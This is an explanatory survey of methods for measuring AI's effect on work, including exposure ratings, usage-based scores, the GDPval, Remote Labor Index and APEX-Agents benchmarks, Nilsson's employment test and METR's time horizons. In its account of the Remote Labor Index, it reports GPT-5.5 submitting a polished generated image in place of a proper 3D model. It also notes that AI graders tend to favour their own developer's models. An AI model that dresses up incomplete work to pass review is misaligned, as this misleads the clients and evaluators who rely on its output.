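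The matching has three steps. GPT-4o first summarises the goal and the action in the style of an O*NET activity. A second program ranks all 332 activities by how close they are in meaning to each summary. GPT-4o then goes down each list, 20 activities at a time, and decides whether each one fits. A typical conversation matches about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's. When three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, their agreement with GPT-4o was about 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with one another was only 0.51, because the activities overlap and many cases have no clear answer.

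An activity counts towards the score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. For each activity that passes, a language model estimates the completion rate c_j, the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user wanted. It also estimates the scope share s_j, the share in which the AI showed that it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. An occupation's applicability score is the sum over these activities of

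w_j × c_j × s_j,

where w_j is the activity's importance to the occupation. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate one score for user goals and another for AI actions, then average the two.

Suppose three activities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a job. The first has a completion rate of 80% and a scope share of 60%, the second has 70% and 50%, and the third hardly appears in the conversations. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.35.

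Media and communication workers had the highest average among groups of similar occupations, at 0.38, ahead of sales representatives for services (0.35) and information and record clerks (0.33). Individual occupations with high scores include interpreters and translators, writers, mathematicians and customer service representatives. Home health aides and nursing assistants averaged 0.04.

Oddly, baggage porters, bellhops and concierges scored 0.30, just above computer occupations at 0.29, probably because answering a customer's question counts as the same activity at a hotel desk as in a chat window. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that the scores depend strongly on the 0.05% threshold, so a score of 0.30 means little except in comparison with other occupations' scores.

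### Anthropic's observed exposure

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, matches conversations with its Claude models to O*NET's individual tasks. In March 2026 Anthropic combined these data with the Eloundou ratings in a new measure, observed exposure. A task counts as covered if the ratings put it at E1 or E2 and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which Claude assists a person gets half. In simplified form, an occupation's score is

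t_1·m_1 + t_2·m_2 + … + t_N·m_N,

where t_j is the share of working time spent on task j, and m_j is 1 for automated use, 0.5 for assistance and 0 for a task that isn't covered.

If the clerk in the table spends equal time on all ten tasks, one automated task and three assisted ones give a score of 25%. With the same weights, β would be 50%.

Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers reached 67%. About 30% of workers were in occupations with a score of zero, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics.

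Computing and mathematical occupations as a group scored 94% on the Eloundou ratings and 33% on observed exposure. Anthropic concludes that AI use is far below what is possible. That is probably right, but the scoring exaggerates the gap, because a job in which people used Claude for every task would still score just 50% if Claude only assisted them.

Anthropic calls observed exposure a measure of displacement risk, and *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) presented it as a map of threatened jobs. This reading is more reasonable for observed exposure than for Microsoft's score because observed exposure gives extra weight to automation. But the data only cover which kinds of tasks customers send Claude, not whether they employ fewer people to do them.

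### Why ratings and usage differ

Raters can judge a task that nobody has yet given to AI. For example, the Eloundou ratings class authorising drug refills and informing pharmacies as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do this task. Anthropic thinks the rating is correct and suggests that legal limits, special software or the need for human checks can keep such tasks out of the data.

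The ratings fit well with the tasks people use AI for. Only 3% of Claude use was for tasks rated E0, although raters gave about half of all tasks that rating. This is good evidence that the raters rarely dismissed tasks people wanted AI's help with. It doesn't show that they were right about the tasks they rated as exposed that don't appear in the data.

Usage also depends on who the users are. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, ran an analysis like Anthropic's on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who had received free access. The arts had the largest share of use, whereas computing had the largest share in Anthropic's analysis. Only 0.4% of occupations used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's first report. Some of that difference may come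 from the method, since Somerstep and colleagues had fewer conversations and had to choose a different cut-off for counting AI as used for a task.

Even chats from an office product cover only part of office work. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the chat function of M365 Copilot, which Microsoft sells to companies, and estimated that 82–89% of its use was for work. When they compared the chats with what bank employees do, activities that make up an estimated 37% of the work in banks, such as negotiating contracts, were missing or too rare to count. AI may be unable to do some of these activities, but others may be ones that employees haven't tried with AI or do with another program.

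Usage data can show work that job descriptions barely mention. Writing and editing made up more than 20% of what M365 Copilot users wanted to do, a much larger share than in the O*NET-based estimates of work in the industries studied. Few occupations list editing as an official task, but people in many jobs spend time rewriting emails and reports, so a rater who follows the task list will miss much of this work.

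Heavy use is therefore decent evidence that AI is useful for a task, but we can't conclude much from a lack of use. Policymakers need the ratings to estimate how far AI could spread, and usage data from several companies to see where it already has.

### Adding liability and safety

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) accounts for the consequences of AI mistakes, which the ratings and usage scores leave out. Its Tech-Risk model gives each work activity one score for technical feasibility and another for the risk from a failure. Four language models scored all 2,087 of O*NET's detailed work activities, and a fixed table converts each pair of scores into an automation index.

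| Consequence of failure | Feasibility 1 | Feasibility 2 | Feasibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (minor) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 (moderate business loss) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 (serious litigation) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 (injury or death) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Activities with a feasibility of 0 always get an index of 0. A task gets the lowest index among its activities, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance. If four of a task's five activities are fully automatable and the fifth has an index of 0 because it could kill someone, the task scores 0, whereas a plain average would give it 0.8.

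Data scientists score highest, at 0.71, followed by editors at 0.70 and mathematicians at 0.69. Only 41 of the 923 occupations score 0.6 or more, and just over half score below 0.3. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both score 0. The surgeons score 0 because of the rule that any risk of injury rules out automation, so their score isn't a finding about surgery. The rule seems too strict, since driverless taxis already carry passengers even though a failure could kill them.

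Gao and Huang had 31 experts check 100 of the activities. The experts' feasibility ratings closely matched the models' (a rank correlation of 0.88), but their risk ratings did not. For managers, lawyers and similar experts, the correlation for risk was 0.53. On the 34 activities the models disagreed on most, this group gave an average risk score of 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51.

Gao and Huang kept the models' lower scores, arguing that the table already penalises risk and that raising the scores would count it twice. This argument isn't convincing for activities near a cut-off. If an activity with a feasibility of 3 belongs at risk level 4 but the models rate it 3, its index is 0.7 instead of 0.3, and the penalty for litigation doesn't apply. Stricter and looser versions of the table barely changed the ranking of occupations, but they used the same risk scores, so they can't show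 whether the scores were right.

The model is still a useful correction to ratings based only on time saved. A chatbot may halve the time needed to draft a contract, but someone has to take responsibility for the result. The risk scores would be more credible if tasks were scored within each occupation, because a small bookkeeping error does less harm in a club's accounts than in a hospital's drug records.

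### Differences between countries

The Eloundou and Tech-Risk scores assume American conditions. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) uses a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to rate 18,797 tasks separately for 124 countries. The ratings cover every kind of automation, including robots and ordinary software. A task counts as exposed in a country if current technology could take over a meaningful part of it there at acceptable quality and cost.

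The exposed share of tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. When local conditions replace American ones, 43% of the ratings in low-income countries change from exposed to unexposed, compared with 7% in high-income countries. The model's explanations suggest why. For example, software can check land titles where a country has formal registries, but not where the work depends on knowing the local office. AI is central to about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest, so an index of AI alone would miss most of the feasible automation in poor countries.

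A language model might rate a country lower just because it is poor, so external checks on the ratings are important. Garg and colleagues predicted how many firms in each of 23 European countries use AI, fitting each prediction without that country's data. Adding the country-specific ratings to fixed scores and measures of readiness reduced the error for 19 countries.

The ratings are much less reliable for single tasks. When a task's rating in a country is one standard deviation higher, its relative Claude use is only about 0.02 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.19 for broad groups of activities. The Atlas therefore seems suitable for comparing countries or large groups of occupations, but a firm in Kenya shouldn't rely on its rating of one task.

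### Measuring progress with task scores

Labels go out of date as AI improves. The Eloundou raters had the text-only chatbots of early 2023 in mind and treated the ability to handle images as extra software. Some tasks they labelled E2 would probably be E1 today. Observed exposure has the same problem because it uses the 2023 ratings to decide which tasks can count. A task rated E0 then still scores zero, however often people now use Claude for it. Anthropic acknowledges that the ratings could be updated.

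A change of rater could be mistaken for progress in new ratings, as it could in ADeLe's grades. When Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the tasks again with a slightly different rubric, average exposure across occupations fell from 0.33 to 0.26. A new rater would therefore have to judge both the chatbots of 2023 and the current ones.

A score based on usage can rise because new users sign up, even if the AI's abilities haven't changed. Suppose an activity rises from 0.04% to 0.06% of conversations because more accountants have signed up. The activity now passes Microsoft's threshold, and if it has a weight of 0.2, a completion rate of 80% and a scope share of 60%, it adds almost 0.1 to the occupation's score.

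This probably happened in the monthly series that Tomlinson and colleagues calculated with one method for January to September 2024. The average applicability score rose almost every month, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider range of activities. It took 20 activities to cover three quarters of users' goals in the first month and 28 in the last. The completion rate rose only slightly, and the scope share hardly changed. Another analysis of Copilot over the same months found that individual users narrowed their range of tasks, so the greater variety probably came from changes in who was using Copilot.

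Counts and colleagues also tracked what people wanted from M365 Copilot from June to September 2025, using the same method throughout. Requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of the total, while requests to improve a text rose from under 22% to 28.5%. The share of programming requests also fell, possibly because programmers had moved to AI tools built into their coding software. A falling share in one product is therefore not evidence that AI has become less useful for programming.

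A comparison over a longer period shows a larger increase but is less reliable. For February 2026, Counts and colleagues report an applicability score of 0.64 for computing and mathematical occupations, about twice the 2024 level. They used nearly the same method, but the users were employees of companies around the world, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, matched the conversations to activities. It checked only the 20 most likely activities for each side of a conversation and found about half as many matches as GPT-4o had in 2024. Better AI may well explain part of the increase, but the published figures don't show how much.

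The Tech-Risk model and the Atlas each describe a single point in time. The Tech-Risk scores were published in 2026 but came from models released in 2024, such as Llama 3.1, whose training data could include little about later AI systems.

The completion rate is the part of these measures that best reflects AI's ability, but it can mislead. As people learn what a chatbot can do, they give it harder tasks, so the rate may stay flat while the AI improves. Microsoft could avoid this by keeping a fixed sample of requests from 2024, with users' permission, giving it to each new model and having the same people grade all the answers. Any change in the results would then come from the AI.

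## Testing AI on samples of paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has AI models do professional tasks instead of asking people to rate the tasks from descriptions. A model receives the request and files a professional would receive, and experienced people in the same occupation compare its result with the professional's.

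### Choosing occupations and tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations for *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), including manufacturing, finance, health care and government. In each sector, they took the roughly five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. To identify these, they used GPT-4o to classify the O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on important and frequent ones. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

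People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a possible client from a spreadsheet of prices. At least three reviewers checked each task, partly to make sure that someone else in the occupation could do it with the information provided. The professionals estimated that the tasks take about seven hours on average. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the launch scores come from this smaller set.

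### Wins and ties

Graders rank unlabelled results, and each comparison takes more than an hour. For the launch, each model did each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders may sometimes have guessed which result came from AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Professionals often disagree about which of two results is better. Two graders of the same attempt agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. Cases where only one grader called a tie counted as half an agreement. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, but the average of many varies much less.

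The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports a top score of 74% in February 2026, for GPT-5.2 Pro.

Both figures count a tie as a success. If W is the share of comparisons that a model wins and T the share it ties, its score could be W, W + T/2 or W + T. The choice makes a large difference for the two leading models of February 2026.

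| Treatment of ties | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| As losses (W) | 60% | 50% |
| As half a win (W + T/2) | 67% | 60.5% |
| As wins (W + T) | 74% | 71% |

The two models are 3 points apart if ties count as wins and 10 points apart if they count as losses. The treatment of ties also changes which score means equality with professionals. A model that wins as often as it loses scores 50% if each tie counts as half a win, but 50% plus half the tie rate if ties count as wins. For the second model in the table, which tied 21% of the time, that would be 60.5%. Both models scored above 60.5%, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 had scored below even 50%.

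The scores of 74% and 71% are OpenAI's own and don't cover the stronger models released since February. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the public tasks on models from many developers. According to Brand and Burnham, however, it has used an AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare the models only with one another, so the results can rank models but can't show how often they match a professional. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, which is a sign of efficiency but doesn't show which model did better work.

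### The cost of checking

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how long a task would take if a professional let a model try it once, reviewed the result and redid the whole task if the result wasn't good enough. If H is the time a person needs for the task, M the model's time, R the time for the review and w the model's win rate, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)·H.

On average, a professional took 404 minutes to do a task (H) and 109 minutes to review a model's output (R). GPT-5 took between four and five minutes (M) and had a win rate (w) of 39%. Including the review and the work the professional would have to redo, the average total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. Without them, GPT-5 would appear to be 90 times faster than a person. A model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, or about 28% here. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the professional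 down.

The estimate is harsh in one respect, because people can often repair a weak draft without starting again. Other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost and most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. But they also judged about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes results such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. The formula leaves out the harm such a mistake could do if the reviewer misses it.

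### Whole freelance projects

The same generation of models did far worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. They bought most of the test's 240 projects, already finished, from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's result, and the reported price and working time. On average, the projects cost $633 and took 29 hours, though half cost $200 or less.

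Three evaluators compare the AI's result with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI passes if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

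At launch, the best system, an agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, while GPT-5 had 1.7%. Nearly half of the AI results were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and some files wouldn't open. A common failure was a video lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Agreement will be a better test of the evaluators when more of the AI results are good enough for people to reasonably disagree about them.

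By July 2026 the best automation rate had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.) The models had improved, but they were also tested under better conditions. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first round had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their drafts. These changes probably account for part of the rise, but nobody has published the old models' results under the new conditions.

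Known prices also make it possible to estimate savings. Mazeika and colleagues call their measure autoflation. It compares the cost of having freelancers do every project with the cost of using AI wherever it succeeds more cheaply:

1 − (sum of the lower cost for each project) / (sum of the freelancers' prices).

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and AI can complete only the first, for $10. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%, although the automation rate is 33%. But a client who doesn't know in advance which projects AI can complete may pay for it to attempt all three. If each attempt costs $10, the saving is only 7%. Fable 5, however, had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each accepted result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price.

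Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on two new ones. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. An evaluator has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and AI judges are still poor at operating such programs. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for tracking relative progress.

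### Tasks in a cluttered office

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from the expert-recruitment company Mercor, tests whether AI can find the right information among many files, which GDPval and the RLI mostly don't test. Teams of investment bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days, and their emails, spreadsheets and reports became 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. Most of the 480 tasks require a short written answer, such as a company's price-earnings ratio based on a particular valuation model and set of accounts.

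Each task has one to ten criteria, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. Gemini 3 Flash grades the answers, and it was right on 98.5% of 747 decisions that experts had also made. AI grading seems much more reliable here than for 3D models, because the criteria are short factual statements. Gemini 3 Flash also had the best score at launch, 24.0%, but the judge didn't see how answers were produced, and the small sample showed no sign that it favoured its own.

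Every agent tried every task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.7% of tasks at least once and 13.4% every time, so its results varied on about 23% and it never solved the other 63.3%. If it had instead had a 24% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would have solved 89% at least once and almost none all eight times. The 13.4% may be the most useful figure for an employer, who is unlikely to want to run the same request eight times and work out which answer is right.

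The low scores partly reflect how the professionals wrote the tasks. They could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then make the tasks harder, so the tasks are probably more difficult for AI than a random sample of the same work. This may also have affected the ranking. Those three models all scored about 18%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which weren't used to test drafts, took the top two places. A company's smaller Flash model would usually score lower than its Pro model.

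By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best score to 30%. Later results should be compared with care, because different groups run the tasks differently. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which uses APEX-Agents to compare ways of connecting agents to software, warns that its scores aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard, where models run at maximum reasoning effort with a newer version of the tools.

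### One model, three scores

GPT-5.2 has taken all three tests, though not always at the same reasoning setting.

| | GDPval | RLI | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals from their own work | Finished freelance projects | Written by professionals within simulated projects |
| Information supplied | What the task needs | What the project needs | Far more than the task needs |
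| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Typical result | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Images, video, audio, 3D models | A short written answer |
| Pass mark | At least as good as the professional's | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Every criterion met |
| Graders | People in the occupation | Trained evaluators | An AI model |
| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% | 23% |

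The pass mark explains little of the difference between GDPval and the RLI, because both count results that are at least as good as a person's. The evidence that project length explains it is mixed. Models win less often on longer GDPval tasks, but their success on the RLI doesn't fall with the time a freelancer needed. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't convert its RLI results into time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete.

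The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and the RLI of visual and audio work. The RLI excludes work that evaluators couldn't inspect on a web page, such as back-end programming, which would presumably have suited the models better. Mazeika and colleagues see GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, and the RLI as a test of complete projects.

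Both scores can therefore be right. Suppose a marketing assistant spends 70% of the week on reports and 30% on video. If GPT-5.2's success rates on the two tests carried over to this job, it would do about half of the work successfully (0.7 × 71% + 0.3 × 2.5%).

APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet GPT-5.2 failed most of them. It met 38.7% of the criteria in an average task but met all of them in only 23% of tasks, so requiring every criterion accounts for some of the difficulty. The search through irrelevant files and the selection of hard tasks may account for more. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a paper from a developer of AI agents, similarly describes APEX-Agents as a test of persistence across files and applications, and GDPval as a test of the quality of finished work.

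A model's results can also depend on how a task is specified. OpenAI rewrote the GDPval requests to be less than half as long, leaving out details such as where to find the data or what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. People often get requests like these at work, but they can also ask a colleague for the missing details.

### Tests generated from O*NET tasks

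All three tests are expensive to build because they depend on professionals. Somerstep and colleagues tried to remove people from the process by having a language model write a test from O*NET's task statements. The test is part of their Open Source Economic Index (June 2026), which also measures AI use.

Their program first matches each statement with software tools that could help with it, based on how similar their descriptions are. It then combines three of these matches, which the language model Kimi-k2.5 turns into a workplace request with a list of the correct steps. This produced almost 5,000 scenarios for nine occupations. An AI judge checks whether the agent used the right tools with the right inputs, followed the intended order, and kept to what the tools returned.

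On the same test, Kimi-k2.5 made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the workflow. It was thus much better at following the general steps of a job than at getting each tool call right, and a wrong call can ruin the result. If a job needs three calls and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, all three will be right only about 22% of the time.

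In a second version, the request left out important information and the agent could question a simulated user. The agent often asked for only some of what was missing. Access to the simulated user improved the agent's progress through the workflow but made its tool calls and factual claims less accurate. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that people who work with such an agent still need to check the intermediate steps.

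The main weakness is that Kimi-k2.5 wrote the scenarios, attempted them, and simulated both the tools and the user. A simulated accounting program may behave exactly as the agent predicts, whereas a real one may reject a date format or contain two customers with the same name. Somerstep and colleagues argue that starting from O*NET avoids the ambiguity of custom tasks like those in GDPval and the RLI, but an O*NET task is only a sentence, so the model still has to invent nearly everything that makes it difficult. The scenarios also don't require finished files. The method is promising as a cheap way to find weak points across many occupations if professionals check a sample of the scenarios and the agent works with real software.

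### How much work the samples cover

Tests for AI agents focus heavily on software. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 such tests, with 72,342 tasks in total. GPT-5 matched a sample of the tasks to O*NET's job families and work activities, and a manual check of 90 examples found about 90% agreement. Computing and mathematics dominated the results, although that job family accounts for only 7.6% of American workers.

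Management made up 1.4% of the examples and law 0.3%, even though 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. Wang and colleagues say researchers choose tasks for convenience, preferring work that they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically. Researchers can check a program by running tests, but they may have to wait two years to find out whether a reorganisation plan worked.

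GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43. The reported percentages correspond to 11 of O*NET's 23 job families and 24 of its 41 general work activities. OpenAI counted 26 activities, so the two analyses agree fairly well. But one example is enough for an activity to count as covered, and the public part of GDPval includes only 208 of 1,470 individual tasks, or 14%. The RLI appears much narrower, with 5 job families, but Wang and colleagues could see only nine of its projects.

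GDPval covers many occupations, but its average isn't representative of employment. Each occupation contributes five public tasks, so one with millions of workers has the same weight as a small one. Five tasks are also far too few to tell whether AI matches the professionals in any single occupation, which limits what can be concluded from the published win rates by occupation.

All these tests leave out much of a working week. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs and 28% on meetings and other communication. GDPval leaves out tasks that need communication between people, and the RLI leaves out work that involves the client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. A perfect score on either therefore wouldn't show whether AI could do the part of the job done in conversation.

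A larger sample can at least reduce the uncertainty about the tasks that do fit. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 tasks based on O*NET. It found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. However, it included only text tasks that a language model could address, so it doesn't show how well AI does work like the RLI's videos and floor plans.

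### Still benchmarks, and often the developer's own

GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents are benchmarks too, with fixed items and scoring rules. Their items are much closer to paid work than mathematics problems are, but the tests can still saturate or leak. Patwardhan and colleagues say GDPval has no upper limit because stronger models could one day replace the professionals as the standard of comparison. The test would then still be useful for ranking models, but its scores would no longer show how models compare with people.

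Leaks are a greater risk for APEX-Agents, whose tasks are all public, than for the RLI, which keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. A separate problem is that models can search the web while doing GDPval's published tasks, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of these are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write when a model can look up what happened.

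OpenAI wrote GDPval, chose its graders and reports its own models' scores. A developer has good reasons to do this, since it can pay hundreds of professionals and knows where its models tend to fail. OpenAI published a launch result in which a competitor's model came first, which is some evidence of fairness. It also disclosed more detail than is available for many independent tests, including the prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points by making the model check its formatting.

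A developer's test can favour its own models even without cheating. The developer decides which occupations and file types to include, and may be drawn to work its models already do reasonably well. It can train on tasks similar to the test's without copying them. It also chooses how to run each model. OpenAI tested Claude through Anthropic's website and OpenAI's models through a different setup, and either choice could have moved the scores by a few points. OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts when judging strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that models tend to favour their own answers.

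A test run independently of AI developers can still be inaccurate. The organisations behind the RLI don't sell the leading models, but its early setup may have made those models look worse than they were. A good arrangement would let developers help write tasks and check that their models run properly, while an outside organisation kept most of the tasks private and hired the graders. OpenAI still has 1,100 unpublished GDPval tasks, so it could give some of them to such an organisation without writing new ones.

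## From single tasks to whole jobs

Tests such as GDPval give an AI system one task at a time, and even the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index end once the client has the files. A bookkeeper who has sent an invoice still has to remember which customer disputed last month's bill, notice when a payment is late, and decide what to do first in the morning. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed measuring AI by whole jobs like this one.

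### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson proposed the employment test, which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress towards that goal is the share of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces the 22 jobs he sampled from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The sample includes receptionist, dishwasher, paralegal, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, later discussed the test alongside the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation.

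He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered that human-level AI must mean at least that, since humans do all of them. He also decided to test whether machines could do a job, not whether employers had replaced anyone, because many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

Running the test would require a fixed list of jobs, an exam for each, and a pass mark. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests vocational exams, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI concedes that this is a little unfair, because probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. The jobs would also need to be weighted, or geographers would count as much as retail salespeople.

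Exams written for people, like O*NET's list of skills, assume basic human abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis describes this problem in a chapter for the OECD. For example, a licensing exam doesn't need to test whether a driver will still remember a delivery address a few hours later.

A trial at work would cover more, but it would be slow. A system would have to complete 59 working weeks in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 5% of weeks. Testing 1,500 jobs this way would take about 1,700 years of work. Copies of an AI system could work in parallel, but someone would still have to judge the results.

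Nobody appears to have run the full test. The OECD tried something much smaller, asking experts to rate AI on 13 tasks from six occupations instead of having machines do them. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* explains that even this was difficult because such tasks often involve physical work in unstructured surroundings and are unfamiliar to the computer scientists judging them.

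### Twenty steps in a row

It would be much cheaper to test a job's tasks separately and add up the results. But the sum can mislead when later steps depend on earlier ones. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and its failures are independent, the chance that it gets all n steps right is

p^n.

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 dependent steps without an error about 36% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it completes all 20 about 82% of the time.

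| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% adds only four points to a benchmark score, but it more than doubles the share of 20-step jobs completed correctly.

Most workplaces don't let every error run to the end, however. Suppose a check catches a share c of the failed steps and the system gets one more try at each. The success rate per step becomes

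p + (1 − p)·c·p.

With p at 95% and a check that catches 80% of failures, the chance that a step succeeds within two tries is 98.8%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%. A perfect check would raise the latter to 95%. So a mediocre system with good checks can do about as well as a much more reliable system without them. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A system that has misread a contract may well misread it again, and a second try can't undo a payment already sent to a fraudster.

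Errors can also cluster in certain orders. Suppose 80% of orders are routine, with 99% success per step, and 20% are unusual, with 79%. The average is still 95%, but the system completes 66% of orders without an error rather than 36%, because most of its mistakes fall on the same few orders. An employer who can recognise the unusual orders can avoid most of the mistakes by giving those orders to a person. If the employer can't recognise them, almost every unusual order will contain a mistake.

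### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR uses estimates for some tasks because it lacks reliable timings. An AI agent then attempts each task six times.

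The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the task's length, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% horizon, since P is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the length at which P is 0.8, which works out as

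h / 4^(1/b).

For a hypothetical system with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a b of 0.8, the 80% horizon is about 85 minutes. If the curve held for tasks that short, the 99% horizon would be a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, much as in the example of the unusual orders, so retrying would not have helped on many of the tasks it failed.

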